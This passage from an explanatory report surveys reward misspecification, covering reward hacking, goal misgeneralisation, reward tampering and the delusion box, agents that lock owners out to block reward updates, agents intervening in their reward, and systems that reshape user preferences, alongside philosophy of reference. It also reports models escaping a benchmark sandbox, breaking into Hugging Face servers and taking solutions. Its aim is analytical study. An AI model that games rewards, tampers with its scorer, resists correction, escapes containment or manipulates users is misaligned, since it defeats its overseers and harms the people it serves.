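| Answer | Original probability | Acceptability q | Spurious score s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The hack gets the highest reward although it is the least acceptable. It is so rare at first that the reward looks reliable, with a correlation of about 0.88 between r and q. Gans calculates that average acceptability starts at 0.743 and approaches 0.4 as λ goes to zero. Applying the formula at values in between gives the whole path:

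| λ | Share of hacks | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Acceptability rises and then falls, as the gold score does in Gao and colleagues' curves. At first, optimisation mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are gone, it can raise the reward only by replacing good answers with hacks. Acceptability falls by more than half over the last 0.02 of reward.

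Such damage is also hard to undo by selecting among the model's answers. The original model gives the good answer about half the time, so a designer can sample a few answers and pick a good one, but at λ = 0.002 only about one answer in 900 is good. Gans makes a related point about training on one fixed weighting of several criteria. If the designer later needs a different weighting, a strongly optimised model may hardly ever produce the answers that are now best.

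Splitting a reward r into a true part q and a spurious part s explains less than it seems to, because for any r and any α below 1, we can make r = αq + (1 − α)s hold by defining s as (r − αq)/(1 − α). The split is a claim about the world only if we identify s independently, for instance as length. The same algebra lets us describe an omission as an addition. If a reward model ignores factual errors, we can say that it leaves out accuracy, or that its spurious part gives inaccurate answers a bonus that cancels the penalty they deserve. Both descriptions give the same scores and therefore lead to the same behaviour.

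### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

So far, this report has treated a fall in true reward as evidence that the agent pursued the proxy. Alex Turner, who co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, challenged this reasoning in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, and that the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal or even represent it.

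The mathematics of a simple learning rule supports part of this. Suppose that an agent chooses action a with probability π(a), and a standard method called policy gradient adjusts its tendency to do so. With the usual way of turning tendencies into probabilities, the average adjustment is proportional to

π(a) · (R(a) − R̄),

where R(a) is the reward for the action and R̄ is the agent's average reward. An action that the agent tries once in a million times hardly affects training unless its reward is enormous. If a car starts out by imitating careful drivers and almost never tries 180 km/h, training on −T may leave it at 120, even though −T is highest at 180. The reward omits safety, but the car still drives fairly safely because it learned to do so before the reward was applied.

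A trained policy can depend on a quantity its reward omits, and it can also ignore one that the reward names. The standard example of the second case is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game called CoinRun. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

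In one case of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the designers wanted an agent to get a coin and rewarded exactly that. But reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end required the same behaviour in every training level, so the training data could not distinguish the two goals. The agent therefore learned a policy that depended on the end of the level, although its reward depended on the coin. Even a complete and accurate objective would not have prevented this, because the gap was in the training levels. Moving the coin around during training would have given the two goals different scores.

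*Reward Function Design*, a forum post about reinforcement learning agents, traces the problem to the agent's value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan is. The agent uses this estimate to choose plans, and the reward function corrects the estimate only after the agent has carried out a plan. The post's example is that many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The brain's reward system would score taking the drug as good, but these people act on their learned values, which score it as bad.

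The post also describes a dilemma about how long to train an agent. The longer training continues, the more closely the value function fits the reward function, including its mistakes, which the agent learns to exploit. If the designer stops training early, the agent's values may instead depend on the order in which it happened to learn things. This is a prediction about hypothetical future agents whose learning resembles the human brain's, not a finding about current language models. Still, Pan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a Riverraid agent on a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first, then fell as training continued.

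Turner's objection is weaker for a system that works out how it is being scored. In July 2026, OpenAI tested language models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. Instead of working on the problem, the models used a lot of computation looking for a way out of the isolated test environment. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and accessed the benchmark's solutions in its database. This suggests that they had considered what would count as success on the benchmark as well as the problem itself.

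The break-in happened during a test, so it does not show that training had made reward a goal for the models. A model may go after the solutions because it takes a correct answer to be all that the task requires, much as a student might copy from an answer key. But a model that reasons about its scorer can work out a high-scoring action it never came across in training and try it for the first time when it matters, so the limit that kept the imitating car at 120 km/h does not apply to it. Its behaviour also depends on what it believes the scorer measures. If it concludes that the scorer ignores a quantity the designer named, that quantity may affect its behaviour no more than one the designer forgot.

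## Whether a named quantity is the measurement or the thing measured

A heating controller has the objective −(h − 20)², where h is the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius. The designer wants a warm room, but the controller's program takes h from a thermometer on the wall, so h might stand for the room's temperature or the thermometer's reading. The formula is the same under both interpretations, and so are the scores as long as the thermometer works.

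Suppose the room is at 12 degrees and the controller can also switch on a lamp next to the thermometer, which adds 8 degrees to the reading without warming the room. Running the boiler brings both the room and the reading to 20, while the lamp brings only the reading to 20. If h is the reading, both plans score 0, the highest possible score, but if h is the room's temperature, the lamp scores −64.

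A designer who names a measurement leaves out the thing measured, however closely the two have agreed so far. If h is the reading, the warmth of the room is an unnamed quantity, and the earlier analysis applies to it. Without the lamp, the best score at a given warmth w is −(w − 20)², so the optimiser heats the room to 20 because it has no other way to raise the reading. With the lamp, the best score is 0 at 12 degrees as well as at 20. If the objective also includes a small penalty for using fuel, the cold room scores higher.

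### From the airport to the training update

When a car that learns by reinforcement reaches the airport, a GPS receiver reports its position, the reward function turns the report into a number, and training uses the number to adjust the car's network. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which is the number that would encourage the designer's task. An agent can raise the observed reward by acting at several points in this process.

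| Where the agent acts | Example | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | drives to the airport | reward for doing the task |
| Sensor | uses a fault in the GPS receiver to appear to have arrived | the same reward without the trip |
| Reward function, or the number it records | replaces the program with one that always gives the maximum | the maximum in every state, with its sensors still accurate |
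| Feedback that trains the reward function | sends itself an update in the manufacturer's place | a reward function that is easier to satisfy |
| Training update | avoids or steers the training | no extra reward at once, but its present aims survive |

Everitt and colleagues give real cases as well as hypothetical ones like the faulty GPS receiver and the false update. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode. They quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

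Everitt and colleagues count only inappropriate influence on the reward process as reward tampering. The boat that circled in the lagoon did not tamper with anything, because it hit the targets and the game counted them correctly. Its designers had the wrong reward function, which a perfect sensor would not have fixed.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) asks which kinds of agent would falsify their own inputs if they could. Its agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run AIXI, but because it finds the best strategy, we can't blame its failures on poor reasoning.

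Ring and Orseau put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box applies a function to each observation before the agent receives it. Each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box and an ordinary action in the environment. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since even a world without a box can't give more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

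P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 from honest work will switch away from it once P passes two thirds. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Being good at the task therefore only delays the switch, unless honest work already gives the maximum.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the weight of this utility. If it needs ten steps to reach the goal but three false observations would satisfy the utility function, it will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores by guessing its next observation correctly, will have the box produce an easily guessed sequence.

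Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box in the long run. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and it rules out very few by observing what it has told the box to show. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in the environment. However, the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't help a designer who wants a warm room, because its objective doesn't favour warm rooms over cold ones. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not as rigorous theorems, and assume that the agent has explored enough to find the box.

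They then allow the environment to read and rewrite the agent's program. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is preserving its original program. The box already supplies the maximum reward, and the agent can lose it only if something replaces the program that operates the box. Optimising an objective that names only reward therefore also involves self-preservation here. This argument is more specific than the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which count over many possible reward functions.

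### Utility defined on a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed defining utility on an agent's learned model of the environment instead of on its observations. The agent learns the model from both its observations and its actions, so the utility function has to depend on both.

The controller shows why an agent needs to consider its actions as well as its observations when it infers the state of the world. A reading of 20 could come from a warm room with the lamp off or a cold room with the lamp on. A controller that has learned what the lamp does, and has a record of switching it on, will infer that the room is at 12 degrees and score itself −64, so it has no reason to use the lamp. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard compares this with human motivation. He says that watching a film changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of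 the real one, and that the two models affect what he wants in very different ways.

An obvious objection is that the model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a note by Hibbard, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than this. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

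This answers the objection about accuracy, but the utility function must also depend on whichever variable represents the room's warmth, in a model whose variables the designer did not choose. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one model represents 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function defined on these numbers would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. What makes a variable in a model stand for warmth is a question about reference.

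A designer also cannot always leave the agent to discover which hidden states are good. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers rewards that depend on a state the agent cannot observe, and points out that such rewards are in general unlearnable, even without traps that would punish exploration. Suppose an agent is rewarded either when a lamp in a sealed room is on or when it is off, but never sees the lamp or the reward. The agent could not learn from any amount of experience which state is rewarded.

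### Judging the future by the present reward function

Model-based utility deals with false inputs, but an agent might also change the function that scores them. To prevent this, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent able to rewrite any part of its own code should predict where each plan leads and score those futures with its current reward function, not the one it would have by then. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

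Suppose that a household robot has three hours to work, and that its present reward function gives 1 point for each room cleaned. The owner would rather have ironed shirts, and after an hour will install a function that gives 1 point per shirt and nothing for rooms. The robot can clean one room or iron one shirt an hour. It has three plans:

- **Accept** the update: clean one room, then iron two shirts.
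- **Lock** the owner out: spend half an hour securing the door, then clean two and a half rooms.
- **Rewrite** the function: spend the first hour on a version that blocks the owner's update and records 10 points an hour for anything, then sit idle.

| Plan | Reward actually recorded | Present function, actual later behaviour | Present function, assuming the robot goes on cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
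| Accept | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lock | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewrite | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 | 2 |

A robot that maximises recorded reward will rewrite its reward function so that it records more. A robot that scores plans by its present function, which rewards cleaning rooms, has no reason to do this, because it would then sit idle and no rooms would get cleaned. But it will lock the door to stop anyone from updating the function, because it foresees that after the update it would iron shirts, which its present function doesn't reward.

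The last column is for a robot that ignores this effect. It plans as if it would keep its present aims, so it calculates that the update would lose it nothing and the lock would lose it half an hour. When the update comes, it starts ironing, although it did not plan to.

In a causal influence diagram of an ordinary reinforcement learner, one path leads from its action to its later reward function and then to its reward. The first change, scoring with the present function, removes the arrow from the later function to the reward. But the action can still affect the score by a longer path, through the later function, the robot's later actions and the state of the house. The second, ignoring the change in aims, removes that path too.

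Everitt and colleagues find the same split in a small grid world. The initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and visiting the user would correct it to reward diamonds. The best ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function to reward both, then collects both. Of the best agents that score outcomes with the present function, one that anticipates changes in its aims avoids the user and gathers rocks, while one that ignores such changes gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues do not consider this last agent better in every case, because it also does nothing to protect a good reward function from accidents.

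The results depend on some easily overlooked assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, for instance, an agent might gain by changing it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

Another approach is to treat the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. But that could still lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully, and the agent may ignore feedback it wrongly considers uninformative.

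An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function can still tamper with that function's inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, much as if it had taped pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The present function would reward the fake diamonds. If the agent also steers by that camera, it has some reason to keep the view clear, but it loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

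Everitt and colleagues show that some reward function can solve this problem if it takes the whole history of actions and observations as input and if some fixed way of acting does the task reliably. It could reward the agent only for acting in exactly that way, but the designer might as well program that behavior directly. They also develop Hibbard's idea by having the reward function score the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. This works only if the function interprets the beliefs correctly and the agent sometimes gets evidence about its progress. Even with these methods combined, the designer must still specify a good reward function.

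### Whether an agent would test what its reward refers to

The robot's designer wrote its reward function in terms of rooms, but other agents receive only a number and have to work out what it depends on. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that such an agent can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. People may send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

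Suppose the heating controller gets its reward from a computer that monitors the room. The controller can form at least two hypotheses: that the reward depends on the warmth of the room, and that the reward is whatever number arrives in its memory. All its experience so far fits both. It could test them by interfering with the number once. If the room stays cold and the controller still gets a high reward, the hypothesis about warmth is wrong. The hypothesis about the number can't fail this way, because the number is all the controller ever observes of its reward.

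The hypothesis can be worth testing even if it is unlikely. Suppose the controller gives it a probability of 1 per cent, control over the number would add 0.1 to the reward at each step, and the test would reduce the total reward by 1. Over a million steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Over ten steps it is only 0.01, which is less than the reward lost by testing. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or making an agent care only about the near future, as one way to avoid the problem. They also discuss imitating people, risk aversion and inferring goals from human behaviour, and have concerns about all of them.

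The argument that an advanced agent would find interference attractive rests on four assumptions. The first two are that the agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do, and that it rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning. The other two are that it does not start out with a large bias against the hypothesis about the number, and that it can test the two hypotheses with little effort.

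Two more are about whether the agent succeeds. One is that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win. Here the game is for control of the reward, which people could cut off. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with human survival.

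The plausibility of the assumption about bias depends on what the agent has experienced. For a program that has only seen chess boards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer running the game and a memory cell inside it. For a program that works in the physical world and already has a model of computers, including the memory cell adds little complexity. The assumption is therefore more plausible for the general agents that the argument is about than for narrow game players.

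A different objection is that an agent can understand where its reward comes from without wanting the reward. This extends Turner's claim that reward is not the optimisation target to a more sophisticated agent. Critics give the example of a monk who knows that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he pursues.

Defenders reply with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out what brings reward in each game and then pursue that, whatever its deeper motive is. This seems right, but it shows only that a capable agent must keep track of its reward, not that the agent would choose a high number over the thing the number normally indicates. A player can follow the score closely because it shows how the game is going, and such a player has no use for a false score.

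The break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models sought a benchmark's solutions, is relevant to this disagreement but doesn't settle it. Handing in a copied solution would leave the scorer working as designed, so it is closer to what Everitt and colleagues call gaming than to what they call tampering. We also can't infer from one incident how often models do this. An evaluator would have to count both the runs in which a model could have acted on the test or its scorer and the runs in which it did, and the rate could be very different where the scorer was harder to reach.

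### When the thing measured is a preference

The lamp changes the thermometer's reading but not the room's temperature, so there is still a true temperature to compare the reading with. It is less clear that there is an independent true value when the objective names a person's satisfaction. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant whose user, Alice, asks it to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more in the long run than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her old habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, so the measurement of her satisfaction is accurate even though the assistant has changed what is being measured.

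Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. The designer must therefore choose which value of θ supplies the reward function used to evaluate each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his initial preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. If the objective scores each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, the total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three, so influencing him gives a positive total from the third exposure onwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning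 on clicks implicitly optimize this kind of objective.

The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which there are two possible reward functions, the system's actions have predictable effects, and the change in the person is permanent. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, clickbait increases reward immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead accounts for the later loss of trust.

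A system that judges everything by the person's initial preferences is like the robot that scores plans with its present reward function. It protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and it resembles the robot locking the door.

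This objective can also move people away from the preferences it serves. Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that follows his initial wish will encourage him to become one and keep him in that life, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

Using the person's final judgement instead gives the system the most freedom to shape that judgement. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it. The model can then get higher ratings by flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information from them.

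The mathematics does not determine which version of a person should count. The numbers in Bob's case could equally describe someone who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many people would then welcome the influence. One proposal from Carroll and colleagues avoids choosing between versions by allowing only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. A tutor or therapist could then change someone in ways that all those versions of the person would accept. Bob's two versions disagree, so the only policy allowed in his case is to do nothing.

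## What ties a name in the objective to a thing in the world

The designer of the heating controller wants h to stand for the warmth of the room, not the thermometer's reading. Adding a comment to the code, such as "h is the temperature of the room", can't settle this, because the comment defines one name using several others, and something has to tie those to the world too. The ties philosophers have proposed include the speaker's habits, a community's habits, and the history of whatever uses the name. Whether a controller that heats only its thermometer has made a mistake depends on which of these theories one accepts.

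### What a reward of 7 means

On Abel and Ho's account, a reward has meaning only through the preferences it helps to express, and a rule has to combine rewards, like words into a sentence, before they rank anything. Suppose one plan gives rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 on four successive steps, and another gives 3 on the first step and nothing afterwards. If the rule adds up the rewards, the first plan ranks higher, with 5 against 3. If each step counts for half as much as the one before, the first plan's total is only 2, and the second plan ranks higher.

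The account also explains how two differently worded goals can rank outcomes in the same way. Someone who wants to eat out less and someone who wants to cook at home more will rank their weeks in roughly the same order. Abel and Ho point out that the wording can still matter, since it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

But how a reward ranks ways of playing depends on the environment as well as on the reward. In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end would have ranked every way of playing in the same order. On those levels alone, the two rewards meant the same thing, although one concerns a coin and the other a place. Their rankings can differ only if they cover levels that the agent has not yet played.

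### Orderings that no reward expresses

If the meaning of a reward is an ordering, some meanings cannot be expressed by any reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who chooses a task and then writes a reward function to get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. They consider only rewards that depend on the latest step, and they find tasks that no such reward can express. In one of them, Bob must cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

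Suppose the airport car's passenger wants to go out by one road and come home by the other, in either order. There is a motorway and a back road, so the car has four policies, two of them acceptable. The reward is the sum of a score for the road out and a score for the road home. Motorway-then-back-road beats the motorway both ways only if the back road scores higher on the way home, and back-road-then-motorway beats the back road both ways only if the motorway scores higher on the way home. No reward can meet both conditions unless the car's description of its present situation includes the road it took out.

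Tasks that no reward can express are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks at a time, usually for environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting a reward could express only some of them. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task or determines that none exists.

The procedure needs to know the environment, however. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. Suppose the task is to turn left at a junction, and the reward can look only at where the car ends up. If left leads to the airport and right to the harbour, the airport has to score higher. In a town where the two are the other way round, the harbour has to score higher. (Rewarding the turn itself would solve this simple case,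 but the theorem also covers rewards that depend on actions.)

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues identify which preferences a reward can express. They consider preferences between histories, which are lists of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. A reward that depends on the latest step, with a discount that may also vary from step to step, can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of these are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The preference must rank every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as the middle one. And mixing the same third gamble into both options, in equal proportion, must not change the preference between them. Goals that limit an average, such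 as making the fastest trips that keep average fuel use below some figure, can break this last axiom.

The fifth axiom concerns time. Write u for the utility of a history, and put the same step t in front of two histories, A and B. Then

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A shared first step can weaken the preference between two continuations or remove it, but can't reverse it. The passenger who wants two different roads does reverse it, because the better road home depends on the road out.

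The observations in these histories may be the agent's or the designer's, and the designer may see things the agent never does. Either way, the preference compares streams of observations. If the designer sees only the thermometer, a warm room and a cold room with the lamp on produce the same history, so no preference over histories can favour the warm room. The theorem therefore gives the conditions under which numbers can represent a preference, but it doesn't establish what makes that preference about the room.

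### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that nothing makes a word mean one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it in detail.

Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer 125 seems obviously right. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, the person should answer 5 to keep using the word as before.

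Every past answer fits both functions, so past answers can't refute the sceptic. Saying that the person learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't help either. The person has only ever counted small heaps, and may have meant by "count" something that agrees with counting only up to that size. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about any rule that explains "count".

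The sceptic allows that the person remembers everything and knows every relevant fact about their own mind and behaviour, so the problem is not a lack of evidence. If nothing picks out addition even then, there is no fact that the person meant addition. Kripke considers several candidates for such a fact, including a mental image, a special feeling and the simplicity of addition, and argues that each fails. The same reasoning applies to what people mean now, so the sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word, a conclusion Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable".

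A designer who checks a reward on finitely many cases is in a similar position. Suppose the designer has tested the airport car on thousands of trips, all shorter than 57 minutes. Define the "quime" of a trip as its driving time if that is below 57 minutes, and 5 minutes otherwise. The objectives −T and −quime agree on every test. But −quime is −10 for a ten-minute trip and −5 for an hour-long one, so a car that maximises −quime will circle the airport until 57 minutes have passed.

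Ordinary programs can come close to such a reward by accident. If a program stores the driving time as a whole number of minutes in eight bits, the count goes up to 255 and then returns to 0. A trip of 4 hours and 16 minutes, which is 256 minutes, is therefore recorded as 0 and gets the best possible score. Most people would say that this program measures driving time and has a bug. The sceptic can say that it correctly measures a different quantity, the remainder when the driving time in minutes is divided by 256. Both sides agree about what the code does, so reading it doesn't settle whether the result is an error. That depends on what the designer meant.

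### What the replies ask of a designer

One reply to Kripke is that to mean addition is to be disposed to answer with the sum, even for numbers nobody has asked about. But some numbers are too large for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to add them, and a version of quus could differ from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would never survive the journey. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be the same there, whereas a person who added such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

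Errors are a more practical difficulty for this view. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means by "+", then 28 is correct. Similarly, suppose the people who rate a language model's answers consistently prefer longer ones. On a purely dispositional view, length is part of what they mean by quality, so their preference is not a mistake, and a reward model that learned to favour length learned exactly what they meant.

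Jared Warren's version counts only stable dispositions under normal conditions, when the person is clear-headed and not drunk or exhausted. A designer could follow it by using only ratings from rested people with plenty of time. But Smith forgets to carry even when rested, and some raters will still prefer longer answers. To exclude every such case, the designer would need to describe the conditions under which people judge correctly, and it is hard to see how to do that without already knowing which judgements are correct.

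Kripke's reply, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, accepts that no fact about Jones alone makes "plus" mean addition. On this view, people say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes resemble theirs. Saying this about a grocer is useful, for example, when they want to buy five apples. Critics object that "say he means addition when his answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, and that the sceptic can ask what makes anybody follow it and not an altered version.

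If agreement within a community fixes meaning, a designer has to bring the machine into the community's practice. Some recent work on AI alignment starts from this idea, arguing that people follow instructions in similar ways because they share training, social groups and a culture, not because the words leave only one option. A machine told to store as many oranges as possible may squeeze them. The designer can add an exception for squeezing but can't foresee all the other exceptions needed. The work proposes showing the machine how people with various backgrounds carry out commands in many situations, and having them mark its attempts as satisfactory or not, without explaining why.

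Marking attempts like this is close to how developers already train reward models, and it has the same limit. Aouad and colleagues' calculation assumed that comparisons carry no information about answers outside the sample. Real networks do generalise beyond the sample, but the marks don't guarantee that they will do so as the raters would. The community may also have no practice to pass on. If a chess player accidentally knocks over some pieces and spends half a minute putting them back, players may disagree about whether that time should count. They can ask an arbiter, whose ruling then becomes the practice.

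David Lewis argued instead, in 1983, that adding large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is doing something new. Quadding is, in his words, "worse by a disjunction". He held that some properties and functions are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. "Green" therefore means green and not "green before some date and blue afterwards". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections, including that one notion of naturalness may not cover both colours and arithmetic, and that people seem to know what they mean by "plus" without working out which candidate is the most natural.

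For a designer, this reply is useful only if the machine also generalises in natural ways. Machine learning favours some functions over others, but not necessarily the ones people find natural. To a person, "get the coin" is an obvious way to continue from the CoinRun training levels, but the agent often ran to the end of the level instead, which is arguably the simpler rule. Lewis's theory could at most show that this was a mistake, which doesn't assure the designer that the next agent will avoid it.

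Other philosophers, such as John McDowell and Barry Stroud, deny that anyone can explain meaning in terms that don't already involve it. On one version of this view, people can follow a rule because they were trained in a practice, and nothing more basic explains how that training works. Designers would then have no specification of meaning to build from, though they could still train a machine and see what it does in new cases.

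### The frog and the fly

Frogs and thermostats can't tell us what their internal states represent, so theories about this usually start with what causes those states. When a small dark object moves across a frog's view, cells in the frog's eye fire and it snaps at the object. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet, and the frog will snap at that too. If the signal from these cells refers to whatever causes it, then it refers to pellets as well as flies, and the frog is never mistaken about what it sees.

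Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed in the 1980s, avoid this by looking at what the signal is for. The frog's ancestors survived because the signal led them to flies, so it refers to flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong. Jerry Fodor objected that the history fits other descriptions equally well. Whenever an ancestor caught a fly, it also caught some food and a small dark moving thing, and evolution could not favour catching one over the others when all three were the same object. On Millikan's theory, the signal refers to food, since nourishment explains why the ancestors survived. Karen Neander preferred "small dark moving thing", because that is what the frog's eye can detect. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly, even though it gets no food.

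The history also leaves open which link in the causal chain the signal refers to. Each time an ancestor ate, the fly reflected light, the light made a pattern on the retina, and the pattern made the cells fire. Fred Dretske suggested that this is less of a problem for an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways. If either the sight or the smell of an object can produce the signal, no single pattern of light or scent causes it every time, but the object does. A critic can still say that the signal refers to "this pattern or that scent", which Lewis would presumably consider a worse candidate because it is a disjunction.

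With one thermometer, the heating controller has only one way to detect the warmth of the room. A designer can apply Dretske's idea by adding a second thermometer on the far wall and a meter on the heating pipe. The warmth of the room is then the simplest common explanation of all three readings, and the lamp affects only one of them.

A frog's signals have one relevant history, the evolution and life of frogs, while an artificial system has at least two: its design, in which designers choose its parts for a purpose, and its training, which then shapes what those parts do. The table applies the theories to the controller's h.

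| What fixes the reference | What h refers to | Is a high reading caused by the lamp an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes the reading | anything that heats the thermometer | no |
| The designer's purpose in installing the thermometer | the warmth of the room | yes |
| Training in which nobody switched on a lamp | the room or the reading | no answer |
| Training in which switching on a lamp earned full reward | the reading | no |

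The designer's purpose and the system's training can both matter, because they may determine what different things refer to. The h in the reward function is the designer's symbol, and like a mark on a map, it can refer to the warmth of the room because the designer uses it that way. Nobody uses a pattern of activity inside a trained controller as a symbol, so if the pattern refers to anything, it more plausibly does so because of training. The reward can therefore refer to the warmth of the room even if nothing in the trained system does.

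Theories that rely on history have an odd consequence in Donald Davidson's "Swampman" case, where lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a person. The copy has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on these theories its thoughts refer to nothing at first, although it behaves exactly like the original. Similarly, two controllers with identical wiring could differ in what h refers to and still switch on the lamp at the same moment. A designer needs to know the wiring to predict the controller's behaviour, while the history matters for deciding whether to call that behaviour a malfunction.

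### Values that depend on another model's variables

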